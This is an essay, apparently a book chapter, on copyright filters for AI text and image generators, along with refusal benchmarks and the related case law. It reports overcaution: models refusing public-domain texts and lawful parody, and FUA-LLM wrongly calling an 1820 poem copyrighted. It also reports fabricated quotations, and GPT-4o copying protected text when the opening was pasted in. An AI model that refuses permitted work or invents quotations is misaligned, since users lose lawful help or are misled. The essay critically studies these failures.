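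| CARE | Single characters, styles and faces | Part of some characters when it removes several | Related concepts, but much less than retraining does |

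## Letting through public-domain text, facts, quotations and summaries

Someone who asks an image generator for a plumber will usually accept one who isn't Mario, but a request for the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* can only be met with Dickens's own words. Dickens published the novel in 1859 and anyone may copy it, yet *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows a Claude 3 model from Anthropic declining that request because the text would be "a direct copy of copyrighted material".

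Text filters should avoid such mistakes more easily than image filters, because software can compare two sequences of words exactly and block one passage without blocking the subject. It is harder to know whether anyone owns the passage and how much of it a user may quote. Summaries are harder still to judge, because they can draw heavily on a book without repeating any of its sentences.

### Matching runs of words

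Most text matching looks for shared *n-grams*, or runs of *n* consecutive words. The developer splits each book in a reference library into overlapping runs, stores them, and checks the model's output against them. A user can ask about boarding schools for wizards without triggering the filter, because it detects only Rowling's wording.

A filter that looks for five-word runs (*n* = 5) will block ordinary English, because thousands of unrelated books contain the words "at the end of the". A filter with a larger *n* misses lightly edited copies. If someone copies 100 words and changes every tenth one, the longest surviving run is nine words, so a filter that looks for ten-word runs won't detect the copying.

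GitHub's documentation for its coding assistant, Copilot, has described an optional filter of this type. The filter compares a suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code, only a few lines, against public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. Programmers write many short routines in almost the same way because there are few efficient ways to write them, so some matches will be cases of merger.

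American law sets no number of words that anyone may safely quote. In *Harper & Row*, the magazine lost after quoting 300 to 400 words from a book-length manuscript, partly because they came from its most important passages. A critic who discusses a long novel at length might lawfully quote more. Any fixed limit is therefore the developer's policy, and it works badly for short texts. A 50-word limit is restrictive for a scholar writing about *Ulysses* but allows an entire haiku to be copied, so a sensible filter also checks what share of the original the output contains.

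### Blocking the next word

A matching filter can also act while the model is writing. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. MemFree, a method from Daphne Ippolito and colleagues, checks the most likely word before the model adds it to the text. If that word would complete a sequence of words found in a protected text, MemFree rules it out and the model picks another.

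Liu and colleagues tested MemFree on Llama 3, an open model from Meta, by asking for the first 100 words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Without MemFree, the model reproduced them. With MemFree, the output was still introduced as the first 100 words, but after the Dursleys' address it continued with made-up text, including a description of Mrs. Dursley's hair as being like a bird's nest.

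Inventing an opening is a serious defect in a quotation tool. After a refusal, the user knows to look elsewhere, but a student who receives an invented opening may put it in an essay. If the developer's library included public-domain books by mistake, MemFree would garble quotations from Dickens in the same way, without any warning.

It did reduce copying. Across 50 copyrighted bestsellers, the longest run of text that Llama 3 shared with the original fell from an average of 7.8 words to 3.3, and the worst case fell from 98 words to 15. But Ippolito and colleagues argue in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that preventing exact copying is not enough, because a model can still reveal the substance of a passage in slightly different words.

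### How the models of 2024 treated old books

Many assistants have no matching filter for books and rely on the model's training to decide when to refuse. To test this, Liu and colleagues collected 100 bestselling books that are out of copyright in most countries and 100 well-known public-domain poems. For comparison, they used the 50 copyrighted bestsellers and the lyrics of the 100 most-streamed songs on Spotify. They requested each text with two prompts, one asking for it by title and author and the other giving only its first 50 words for the model to continue.

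The table gives the share of requests each model refused, averaged over both kinds of prompt.

| Model | Public-domain poems | Public-domain books | Copyrighted books | Copyrighted lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.5% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 2.0% | 49.0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 48.0% |
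| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Claude 3 Haiku refused exactly as many requests for public-domain books as for copyrighted ones. Its refusals evidently depended on whether the request was for a passage from a book, not on the book's copyright status, which makes it a concept-level filter for quotation. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused requests for old books more often than requests for new ones.

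GPT-4o looks best on average, but its training had taught it to recognize one type of request. It refused 98 percent of requests that named a copyrighted book and none that simply pasted in the opening. In response to one pasted opening, it reproduced 119 consecutive words.

Some of Haiku's refusals may not have been about copyright. Liu and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I apologize", and a model that receives 50 words with no instruction might apologize and ask what the user wants. Still, Haiku refused far more often than the other models under the same rule. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all replaced these models several times since, so the table describes models from 2024, not the assistants people use now.

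### Looking up who owns the text

Liu and colleagues also built a safeguard, called SHIELD like the paper, that checks ownership before it refuses. It has three parts.

The first part detects known works. For each work *c* in a library, SHIELD trains a small statistical model of which words follow which, and uses it to score a text *T* made up of words *w*:

$$P(T \mid c) = \prod_{i} P_c(w_i \mid w_{i-1}, \dots, w_{i-n+1})$$

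In Rowling's first book, "Privet" is almost always followed by "Drive", so "Drive" has a probability near 1 after "Privet". A passage's score is the product of many such probabilities. It stays high if the passage follows the book closely, but soon drops almost to zero for ordinary prose about an unhappy orphan. SHIELD flags any stretch of text that is above a minimum length and scores higher than a threshold.

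The second part looks up the flagged work's copyright status on the web and can store the answer for a limited time. More works enter the public domain every January, so a stored answer can go out of date, and retraining a model each time would be impractical. If the work is free to copy, the language model answers normally. Otherwise, the third part adds examples to the prompt that show the model how to refuse requests for the text but still summarize the book or name its author.

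With SHIELD, GPT-4o's refusal rate for copyrighted books rose from 49 to 100 percent, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0 to 92, and Llama 3's from 5 to 95. Liu and colleagues report that in a separate case study, SHIELD caused no further refusals of public-domain text. It can also save time, since a refusal is much shorter than a recited chapter, and this gives developers another financial reason to have their models refuse.

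A lookup by title can still give the wrong answer. Homer's *Odyssey* is in the public domain, but Emily Wilson's translation, published in 2017, is protected by copyright. The filter has to identify the edition as well as the work.

Copyright status varies by country too, and the SHIELD tests included 20 books that were under copyright in some countries and in the public domain in others. GPT-4o refused 40 percent of requests for these books on its own and 100 percent with SHIELD, including for readers in countries where the book is in the public domain. Liu and colleagues consider the right response debatable and leave it to whoever uses the system. A developer who knows roughly where a user is could apply that country's rule instead of the strictest country's.

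### Copyright notices are a poor guide

In *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models react to copyright notices. They gave six models passages from books, news articles, film scripts and software documentation, and asked the models to repeat, extract from, paraphrase or translate them. Some passages kept their original notice, some had only "All Rights Reserved", and some had no notice.

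Five of the six models behaved much the same in every case, but GPT-4 Turbo copied less when a notice was present. Over the whole test, it refused 53 percent of requests to repeat a passage, 19 percent to translate one, 5 percent to extract part of one, and none to paraphrase one. That pattern doesn't match the law very well, because copyright covers translations and close paraphrases as well as verbatim copies.

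Xu and colleagues treat refusal as the right response and the low refusal rates as a danger, though they say they did not attempt a strict legal analysis. One of their sample requests asks the model to extract the third sentence from a paragraph the user has just supplied. It is hard to see whom that harms, since the user may have written the document, have a license to it, or need one sentence for a review.

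A notice shows only that somebody claims copyright, and somebody could claim it in nearly every email and office report. The United States stopped requiring notices in 1989, so a text without one may still be under copyright. Xu's group found that GPT-4 Turbo copied less when they told it not to follow instructions if the input contained copyrighted content, and less still when they repeated this ten times. A developer who shipped that instruction would prevent people from using the model to work on their own files.

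### Declining the passage and offering something else

*Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won’t* (Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) describes FUA-LLM, short for "fair use aligned", a system meant to help with the user's purpose when it can't supply the text. For example, a student who asks for a scene from *To Kill a Mockingbird* gets advice on analyzing the scene and a suggestion to find the passage in their own copy.

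The researchers trained an open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 252 court decisions on fair use from the US Copyright Office's index. They then used OpenAI models to write 9,000 risky requests in nine categories, including verbatim excerpts, translations, detailed summaries and imitations of style. The newly trained model and the ordinary version each answered every request. Intellectual property lawyers compared the two answers under the four statutory factors of fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. The researchers then trained the model further to prefer the answers the lawyers had chosen.

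For the main test, a classifier estimated the risk *R* that an answer infringed, and people or another model could supply the rating of its helpfulness, *H*. With safety *S* defined as 1 − *R*, the two combine into one score:

$$\text{CAH} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,H\,S}{\beta^2 S + H}$$

If β is 1, the score is the ordinary harmonic mean of helpfulness and safety, which is low whenever either is low. A refusal with a safety of 1 and a helpfulness of 0.1 scores only 0.18. A recited chapter with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.05 scores 0.09. An answer that rates 0.8 on both scores 0.8.

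On three small open models, FUA-LLM scored between 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.28 to 0.35 for MemFree and about 0.2 for SHIELD. It copied about as little text as MemFree. Ten copyright experts rated its answers for legal soundness and usefulness, giving an average of 8.1 out of 10. The lowest average, 7.5, was for requests for verbatim excerpts. The published ratings cover only FUA-LLM, so they don't show how much lawyers would prefer it to the alternatives.

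The test's larger gap is that it drew its requests from the same nine categories of possible infringement, so it rarely checked whether the model could recognize a harmless one. Sharma and colleagues' own examples suggest that the model sometimes can't. It refused a request for the first stanza of Shelley's "Ode to the West Wind", saying that the poem "enjoys strong copyright protection", although it was published in 1820 and is in the public domain. In the full system, a web search should send such a request to an ordinary model, so avoiding this kind of refusal depends on the search.

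Another user asked for a new song with a mysterious story like the one in "Billie Jean", but with new characters and a modern setting. The model declined to mirror the storyline or style too closely and gave songwriting tips. A story that general is an idea, much like Hand's two quarreling fathers, and the user had asked for new expression. Training on risky requests seems to have led the model to treat any mention of a famous work as a risk.

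It also has MemFree's problem with invented quotations. A user wanted the chorus of Adele's "Someone Like You" for a letter to a heartbroken friend. The model refused, then drafted a sentence that attributed a line to the chorus that isn't in it.

In one of the best answers, the model restated the argument of Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* with athletes from a fantasy world, as the user had asked. It kept the ideas about practice and opportunity and replaced Gladwell's anecdotes with examples of its own.

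### When a summary takes too much

SHIELD treats summaries as safe, but FUA-LLM treats detailed ones as risky. Courts have not settled the question either. Two federal rulings in New York in late 2025 let copyright owners pursue AI companies over summaries. Both came at an early stage, when the judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether the case can go ahead.

In *Baldacci v. OpenAI*, authors complained that ChatGPT produced summaries of their novels and outlines for sequels. OpenAI argued that the authors had not attached the outputs to their complaint, and that a summary is inherently too different from a full-length book to infringe. According to the law firm ECJ, the court rejected both arguments. A condensed version may still take the author's character development, narrative structure and specific plot elements, and a jury could find infringement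 if it captures how the author selected and arranged them.

In the other case, *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, news publishers accused the AI company Cohere of producing "substitutive summaries", which people could read instead of the articles. Cohere answered that any overlap consisted of facts. The court agreed that copyright does not protect facts but held that it may protect a newspaper's presentation of them, and that the publishers had plausibly claimed that Cohere's system followed their phrasing, structure and style. It also declined to treat the percentage of copied text as decisive.

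Neither ruling makes every summary suspect. A California court had dismissed some of the claims in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* in 2024 because the authors had not identified any output that resembled their books. Whitford reported in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test in weighing AI output* (May 2026) that judges were still requiring copyright owners to make a plausible case for similarity. Whitford adds that infringing outputs may weaken AI companies' argument that training on protected works is fair use. Developers therefore have a reason to block doubtful summaries even when no one is likely to sue over them, because each one could become evidence in a much larger case over training.

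A news assistant can discuss the news and still reduce the risk by taking the facts from an article, ordering them to suit the user's question, and using its own words. In *Hoehling*, the court let a later book and film use a historian's theory about the *Hindenburg*, and reporting who resigned and when is legally safer still.

### Headnotes and the law they state

The merger doctrine may apply to short factual statements, since there may be only a few accurate ways to word them. The most important recent decision on this question concerns summaries of public-domain judicial opinions.

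Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, puts brief notes called headnotes above each opinion to state its points of law. The startup ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a rival search engine. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train the system, using thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. ROSS's product showed users only passages from the opinions, so an output filter would have found nothing to block. Thomson Reuters sued over the copying done to create the training material.

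The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, changed his mind and ruled that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes, the ABA Journal reported. He reasoned that even a headnote copied from an opinion could be original, because an editor who selects a sentence from a long opinion is like a sculptor who decides what to cut away. He rejected the merger defense because there are many ways to state a point of law.

The Third Circuit affirmed in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* on September 29, 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the headnotes had "a creative spark" and that copyright covered them. She also held that ROSS had not made fair use of them, because it wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

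The headnotes leave little room for creativity. Thomson Reuters tells its editors to be accurate and brief, and generally to follow the court's language. In one example from the District of Delaware's ruling, the Supreme Court had written that an original work "possesses at least some minimal degree of creativity", and the headnote requires that it "has some minimal degree of creativity". A law student who asks an assistant what originality means should get an answer close to both versions.

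Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the judges' treatment of merger "spectacularly wrong". The objection is strong for sentences like that one, but weaker for headnotes that condense several pages. ROSS has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

The trial court's method is useful to filter designers whatever happens next. ROSS's own expert had picked out 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions. Bibas compared each question with the headnote and the opinion, and found infringement only where the question was so close to the headnote, and so far from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. About four-fifths of the headnotes met that standard.

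A filter can make the same comparison whenever a protected text describes one in the public domain. If an answer is as close to the public-domain source as to the protected text, the resemblance is poor evidence of copying from the protected text. A filter that holds only the headnotes would flag the law student's answer, but it could let the answer through if it also held the opinions.

### One novel at four lengths

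Suppose a user asks about *A Game of Thrones* by George R. R. Martin, one of the authors suing OpenAI. The novel has nearly 300,000 words and more than 70 chapters. The assistant could respond at any of four lengths.

| Response | What it takes from the novel | Copyright risk |
|---|---|---|
| One line: an honest lord goes to court to serve his friend the king, and its politics destroy him | The premise, which is an idea | Practically none |
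| A paragraph that names Ned Stark, reveals the secret he discovers and tells how he dies | The main turns of the plot | Low, and reviews do this daily |
| An outline of every chapter in order | Most of the incidents and their arrangement | Real, even if no sentence matches |
| Several pages of text | Martin's sentences | High, unless the use is licensed or fair |

The serious risk of infringement begins somewhere between the one-paragraph summary and the chapter-by-chapter outline. At 100 words a chapter, the outline would come to a little over 7,000 words, 2 to 3 percent of the novel's length. Neither an n-gram filter nor one that measured the share of text copied would flag it. But in *Twin Peaks Productions v. Publications International* (1993), the Second Circuit found that a guidebook infringed copyright by retelling a television series' episodes in detail.

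Events in a novel are not facts in copyright's sense, either. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the same court ruled against a book of 643 trivia questions about *Seinfeld*, because the show's writers had invented everything the questions covered. Copying one such detail is harmless and copying hundreds can infringe, but the court did not set a threshold.

The *Baldacci* ruling makes it less certain how short a summary must be to be safe. One of the outputs the judge considered was a ChatGPT summary of *A Game of Thrones* a few hundred words long, about the length of an encyclopedia's plot section. He decided only that a jury might find that it infringed. If juries did, the safe length for a summary would be much shorter than most readers and reviewers assume. I would be surprised if that view prevailed, since it would put ordinary reference works at risk.

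A filter should pass the premise and the paragraph without any check. For the outline, it can offer a shorter account organized by theme or character, which serves most readers and follows Martin's arrangement less closely. For the extract, it should identify the edition, look up its status, and allow a quotation of reasonable length if the book is protected. The purpose of the request also matters. A teacher who wants the chapter outline to go with discussion questions has a better claim to fair use than a website that wants to save its visitors from buying the book, even if the assistant would give both the same text.

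## Deciding on parody, pastiche and fan works

The purpose of a request matters even more when a user asks for a famous character. Once an output check detects Buzz Lightyear, the developer knows that the picture contains a character Disney owns, but the picture may still be lawful, for instance as a parody.

### Fair use and "Pretty Woman"

*Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) is the leading case on how the four fair use factors apply to parody. The rap group 2 Live Crew asked to record a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The publisher refused, but the group released its version anyway, using Orbison's opening line and bass riff followed by its own crude lyrics. An appeals court thought the song was too commercial to be fair use, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

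The Court reasoned under the first factor, the purpose of the use, that the more a new work adds its own meaning or message, the less its commercial character counts against it. A parody has to borrow from the original because it comments on it. A satire that uses a famous song to mock something else needs more justification, since its author could have used other material. The second factor, the nature of the original, made little difference because parodists nearly always copy famous creative works. As to the amount used, a parodist may take enough for the audience to recognize the target, which often means taking the most memorable part.

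The Court also said that copyright gives no remedy when a parody hurts sales by persuading people that the original is silly, but that lost sales count as harm if people buy the parody instead of the original or a licensed version. The justices sent the case back without declaring the song lawful. They wanted a closer look at how much of the riff the group had repeated and whether its version hurt the market for non-parody rap versions.

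*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) tied the analysis more closely to the particular use, so the same picture can infringe in one use but not in another. The foundation had licensed one of Warhol's prints of Prince to a magazine for an issue about the musician. Lynn Goldsmith, whose photograph Warhol had worked from, also licensed her pictures of Prince to magazines, so the Court found that the purposes were much the same and that the first factor favored her. The Court expressed no opinion on displaying or selling the original prints.

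Copyright law has no separate rule for fan works. In *Suntrust Bank v. Houghton Mifflin* (2001), an appeals court lifted an order against *The Wind Done Gone*, a novel that retold *Gone with the Wind* from the viewpoint of Scarlett O'Hara's enslaved half-sister and criticized its portrayal of slavery. In *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020), another court ruled against a book that put the crew of *Star Trek* into closely copied Seuss illustrations, because it made no comment on Seuss. Most fan art is closer to the second book, since its makers want to celebrate a character. Much of it stays available because copyright owners tolerate it or publish terms that allow it. The owners of *Star Trek*, for example, issued guidelines in 2016 that allow amateur films of up to 15 minutes.

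### Pastiche after the second Pelham case

The European Union has no general fair use rule, but its copyright directive lists specific exceptions, including one for caricature, parody and pastiche. In *Deckmyn* (2014), the EU's highest court held that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and express humor or mockery. Lawyers disagreed for more than a decade afterward about what "pastiche" added to the exception.

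In 1997 the producer Moses Pelham took two seconds of rhythm from Kraftwerk's 1977 track "Metall auf Metall" and looped it under a hip-hop song. On April 14, 2026, in Pelham II, the CJEU (2026) ruled that the pastiche exception covers only works that evoke an existing one, differ noticeably from it, and use some of its characteristic protected elements for an "artistic or creative dialogue that is recognisable as such". The dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement.

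This rule covers tributes, so it is more favorable to fan works than *Campbell*, which favors comment on the original. It still doesn't cover an ordinary picture of Pikachu, however affectionate, because it doesn't differ noticeably from Nintendo's. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* explains that the court also excluded concealed copying, so an artist can't pass off somebody else's design as new and later call it a pastiche.

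The second half of the ruling is more useful for building an output check. It is enough that a person who knows the original would recognize the pastiche, whatever the artist intended. A system with both works could therefore attempt the comparison without knowing why the user wanted the picture, although PSALM's automated pastiche evaluator was one of its weakest. Wolters Kluwer also points out that humorous engagement now counts as pastiche, so every parody seems to qualify, which makes the separate parody exception largely redundant. A filter therefore need not distinguish between the two.

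The CJEU has defined pastiche, but how much dialogue is enough remains unclear. Jones Day's *Music Sampling and Pastiche* (2026) notes that the case goes back to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which has to decide whether the two-second drum sample qualifies. The courts have not settled that question almost thirty years after the song came out, so nobody should expect a classifier to settle such cases in a second.

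### What a developer doesn't know at the time of the request

Suppose three users each ask for a picture of Buzz Lightyear reading a union leaflet in a warehouse, and all receive the same image. A cartoonist prints it beside an essay on how *Toy Story* treats toys as contented workers, a toy wholesaler uses it to advertise a sale, and a union puts it on a recruitment poster. The cartoonist has a good fair use argument, and the wholesaler has almost none. The union is somewhere in between because its joke is aimed at employers, not at *Toy Story*.

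| Fact | Why it matters | When a developer could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| What the joke is about | *Campbell* favors comment on the original | Sometimes from the prompt, often only from the caption or article around the picture |
| How much of the original the picture takes | Third fair use factor, and the EU's "noticeably different" test | Once the picture exists |
| Where the user publishes it, and whether for money | First factor, especially since *Warhol* | After the user has the picture |
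| Whether it replaces sales or licenses | Fourth factor | After publication, if ever |
| Whether the owner has given permission | A license makes the exceptions unnecessary | At once, if the owner or user has supplied a record |

A check before generation has at most the first and last of these. A check on the output adds the second. No filter that runs before delivery can have the rest, because those events haven't happened yet.

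In *From Upload to Output Filters*, De Cock (2025), a lobbyist for technology companies and non-profits, argues against output filters because parody and pastiche depend on intent and context, which a filter lacks. De Cock also argues that most generated material is private until somebody shares it, so the law can address the sharing instead. That second argument works better for a chatbot than for the products that studios complain about. Sora placed its videos in a public feed, and a company that sells a subscription makes and delivers the copy itself, whether or not the customer posts it.

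Asking users for their purpose helps only a little, because if the word "parody" unlocked every character, people would type it whatever they were making. A specific description is harder to exploit. If a user explains what the picture mocks in *Toy Story*, that explanation becomes part of the generator's instructions and will shape the picture, so an output check can test whether the mockery is there.

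### Captain America from Brooklyn

The law professor Katrina Geddes asked ChatGPT for a picture of Captain America as a queer Black man from Brooklyn. It refused, citing a policy against generating certain copyrighted characters. Christopher Buccafusco recounts the episode in a review of her paper *Engineering Semiotic Democracy* for Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend one another's work. Geddes objects that AI companies claim fair use for unlicensed training because their models make new expression possible, then refuse to let users rely on the same defense to create some of that expression.

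She also worries more broadly about who gets to remake popular culture. People who can't draw or paint can use an image generator to put themselves into stories that left them out, and a refusal harms them more than it harms a professional illustrator, who can draw the picture instead. Geddes (2024) made an earlier version of the argument in *How Art Became Posthuman*, objecting that providers automatically block or alter prompts even though fair use depends on the facts of each case. Her proposed remedies are mostly for Congress to enact, and include a rule permitting non-commercial uses, compulsory licenses for commercial ones, and a safe harbor from liability for providers, like the existing one for websites that respond to takedown notices.

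Copyright may not explain this refusal. As Buccafusco notes, Geddes herself accepts that some refusals come from other content rules, such as those on sexual material. If the word "queer" triggered the block, a better copyright filter would not fix the problem. ChatGPT's stated reason is weak evidence either way, because it can differ from the check that stopped the request. Testing two more prompts would have helped identify the cause, one for Captain America with no change of identity and one for a queer Black superhero from Brooklyn whom nobody owns.

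Buccafusco thinks the picture would probably be fair use. It might be, and *The Wind Done Gone* is the best precedent for it. But Marvel has published Black versions of Captain America for years, and in 2021 it introduced a gay one. A court could see another variant as the kind of adaptation that Marvel sells, unless the picture commented on the original hero. His other examples also give his view mixed support. He wants AI users to be able to make the equivalent of 2 Live Crew's song or the Air Pirates' Mickey Mouse. The Air Pirates' underground comics of the 1970s showed Disney's characters having sex and taking drugs, and in 1978 an appeals court ruled against them because they had copied more than their parody needed. That decision came before *Campbell*, and a court might be more generous now, but a developer who let such pictures through would be taking a real legal risk.

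The charge of hypocrisy is also only half right, because companies block outputs partly to defend their training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California held that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use. He noted that the authors had not accused the service of giving users infringing copies, and that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to prevent this. A company that relaxes its filters to allow users' fair use can therefore weaken its own fair use defense.

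Matthew Sag, another copyright scholar, would accept some blocking in exchange for a workable settlement. Buccafusco summarizes a forthcoming article in which Sag argues that licensing deals between AI companies and content owners may be the best arrangement society can get, since the alternative is massive copyright liability. Buccafusco allows that Sag may be right. The argument is persuasive for ordinary fan pictures, since Disney's deal with OpenAI would have given millions of people something they enjoyed and paid for it in a way Disney accepted. It is much weaker for criticism. Acuff-Rose refused 2 Live Crew a license, and the Supreme Court observed that authors seldom license attacks on their work. A system that offers only licensed characters on the owner's terms will leave out the uses that fair use protects most strongly.

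### The studios' case

In the film studios' account, most people use these tools simply to copy characters. In their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), Disney and Universal call Midjourney "a virtual vending machine" for copies of their characters. A subscriber who types a short request for Darth Vader in some setting gets a polished picture of him, with no parody involved. The studios say that Midjourney took in $300 million in the previous year and ignored requests to stop, although it already blocked violence and nudity and so evidently knew how to build a filter.

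Nobody has published figures on how many requests for famous characters are parodies, but the October feed of SpongeBob and Pikachu videos suggests that non-parodic use is very common. A rule that protected every output because a few might be parodies would leave the studios with no remedy against the rest.

A user's fair use defense may not protect the company. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), an appeals court ruled against a commercial shop that copied excerpts into course packs, and would not let it rely on the argument that students could lawfully have made the copies themselves. An image generator differs from a photocopier because it adds a great deal to what the user typed, but a developer still can't assume that a satirist's strong defense also covers the developer.

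Disney and Universal want Midjourney to reject prompts that ask for their characters and to screen outputs for infringing images. Rejecting prompts would block parodies too, because a user who wants to parody Darth Vader has to ask for him. Screening outputs could still allow parodies, depending on what counts as an infringing image. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has said that they don't want to stop AI technology or close Midjourney, only to end the copying of their films and shows. Screening outputs would fit that aim better than rejecting prompts.

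### How the law rewards blocking

The Midjourney case has not yet produced a ruling on any of this. Warner Bros. has joined its suit to the other studios', and the parties have spent much of 2026 arguing over evidence. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some data about their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests. On September 29 the same court approved terms requiring Midjourney to transfer a complete copy of the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model to cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

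The most important question for filters is who counts as the copier. Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) explains that the case concerned a broadband company held liable for its customers' file-sharing. The Supreme Court narrowed that kind of liability in March 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) notes that Midjourney soon asked a judge to throw out the claim that it contributes to its users' infringement, a strategy that had already worked for OpenAI.

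According to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026), Midjourney argues that a provider isn't liable merely because some users exploit its service, and that the studios haven't alleged any active encouragement. The studios reply that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Their complaint accuses Midjourney of advertising with their characters. PayAuthors listed the motion as pending in mid-October.

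If Midjourney wins the motion, its users' intentions will pose less legal risk to it. But the motion doesn't address the direct infringement claim, under which Midjourney itself makes and distributes the copies. The user's role hardly matters to that claim, so a cautious company would keep blocking.

ByteDance gave in to the pressure without a lawsuit. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that the Motion Picture Association's February letter was its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company. ByteDance had described the problem as unauthorized use by its users. The association answered, in a passage quoted by ArcaMax, that ByteDance had trained on the studios' films and "released its service without guardrails".

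By August the tone had changed, and the two sides had signed a memorandum of understanding. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) credits the newer models, Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, with better protection for owners. But The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* reports that neither side has described the safeguards, so outsiders can't judge them. The memorandum isn't a license, and it addresses the complaint about outputs far more than the one about training.

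The Next Web also calls output filters "the easy part", since teaching a model to refuse to draw Iron Man is a solvable engineering problem. Refusing every request for him is fairly easy, but refusing plain copies while still drawing parodies is not. The studios were involved in the discussions and parodists were not, and nothing the parties have published shows whether ByteDance tried to make that distinction.

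Chinese courts have been more precise about what a filter has to achieve. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website that sold access to an image generator that drew Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The site had begun to block the word "Ultraman", but users could still generate him by typing "Tiga", the name of one version of the hero. The court awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and ordered further measures such as keyword filtering. These had to prevent ordinary prompts related to Ultraman from producing pictures substantially similar to the protected ones. The court refused to order the deletion of training data because the site had not trained the model.

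This is a sensible standard. Because it covers only "ordinary prompts", a provider need not stop every user determined to trick the system, and the words "substantially similar" focus the test on the picture. A site could comply without refusing the request, by steering the output toward a different giant in a silver suit. But the order makes no allowance for lawful parody, and Chinese copyright law has no exception that explicitly mentions parody.

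A second case, in Hangzhou, concerned a platform where users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train small add-on models that others could use. The trial court treated the platform as a contributor to its users' infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan, and an appeals court upheld this in December 2024. The courts considered how famous Ultraman was, how the platform made money, and how easily it could have prevented the copying. A provider that follows this reasoning will most closely guard the best-known characters, which are the ones parodists most want to use.

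Europe has a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI models. The second draft would have committed signatories to prevent overfitting, where a model sticks too closely to its training data, so that systems built on the model would not produce output "identical or recognizably similar" to protected works. De Cock objected that this went beyond existing copyright law and could cover work merely "in the style of" somebody. It could also have affected parody, because every parody needs a recognizable likeness to its source.

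The final text, published in July 2025, is better. Under Measure 1.4 of its copyright chapter, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner". They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn against them in the documentation. A lawful parody doesn't reproduce anything in an infringing manner, so signatories have no reason under the code to block one. Still, the chapter provides a complaints channel only for rightsholders, not for users whose pastiche a signatory refuses.

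In *The future of the movie industry in the wake of generative AI*, a study requested by the intellectual property group 4iP Council, Rosati concludes that under EU and UK law both the user and the model's provider may be liable for an infringing output. Terms of use that shift all the blame to users may therefore fail against rightsholders, which would leave the provider to rely on its filter.

### Lessons from upload filters

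Video platforms faced this problem years earlier, when they began to scan uploads for copyrighted music and film. The EU's 2019 copyright directive made large platforms responsible for what users post unless they make best efforts to block works that owners have identified. Poland asked the EU's highest court to strike the rule down because it forced platforms to filter.

In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the court upheld the rule but limited it. It held that a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. It also held that a platform can't be required to block material in advance if deciding its legality would take an independent assessment of the content, which parodies often need. The directive explicitly protects quotation, criticism, caricature, parody and pastiche, and gives users a complaint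 procedure with human review.

These rules don't bind image generators directly, since the directive covers services that store and share what users upload, but the principle applies well to them. If a platform isn't allowed to block a finished video just because its filter can't determine whether the video is a parody, it is odd to treat a model's refusal to generate the same parody as harmless caution.

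Germany turned the principle into numbers. Under its 2021 law on platform liability, a platform may not automatically block an upload that the law presumes to be permitted. The upload must use less than half of the other work, combine it with other material, and earn little or no money. It must also stay within these limits:

| Material | Presumed minor use |
|---|---|
| Film or video | Up to 15 seconds |
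| Audio | Up to 15 seconds |
| Text | Up to 160 characters |
| Picture | Up to 125 kilobytes |

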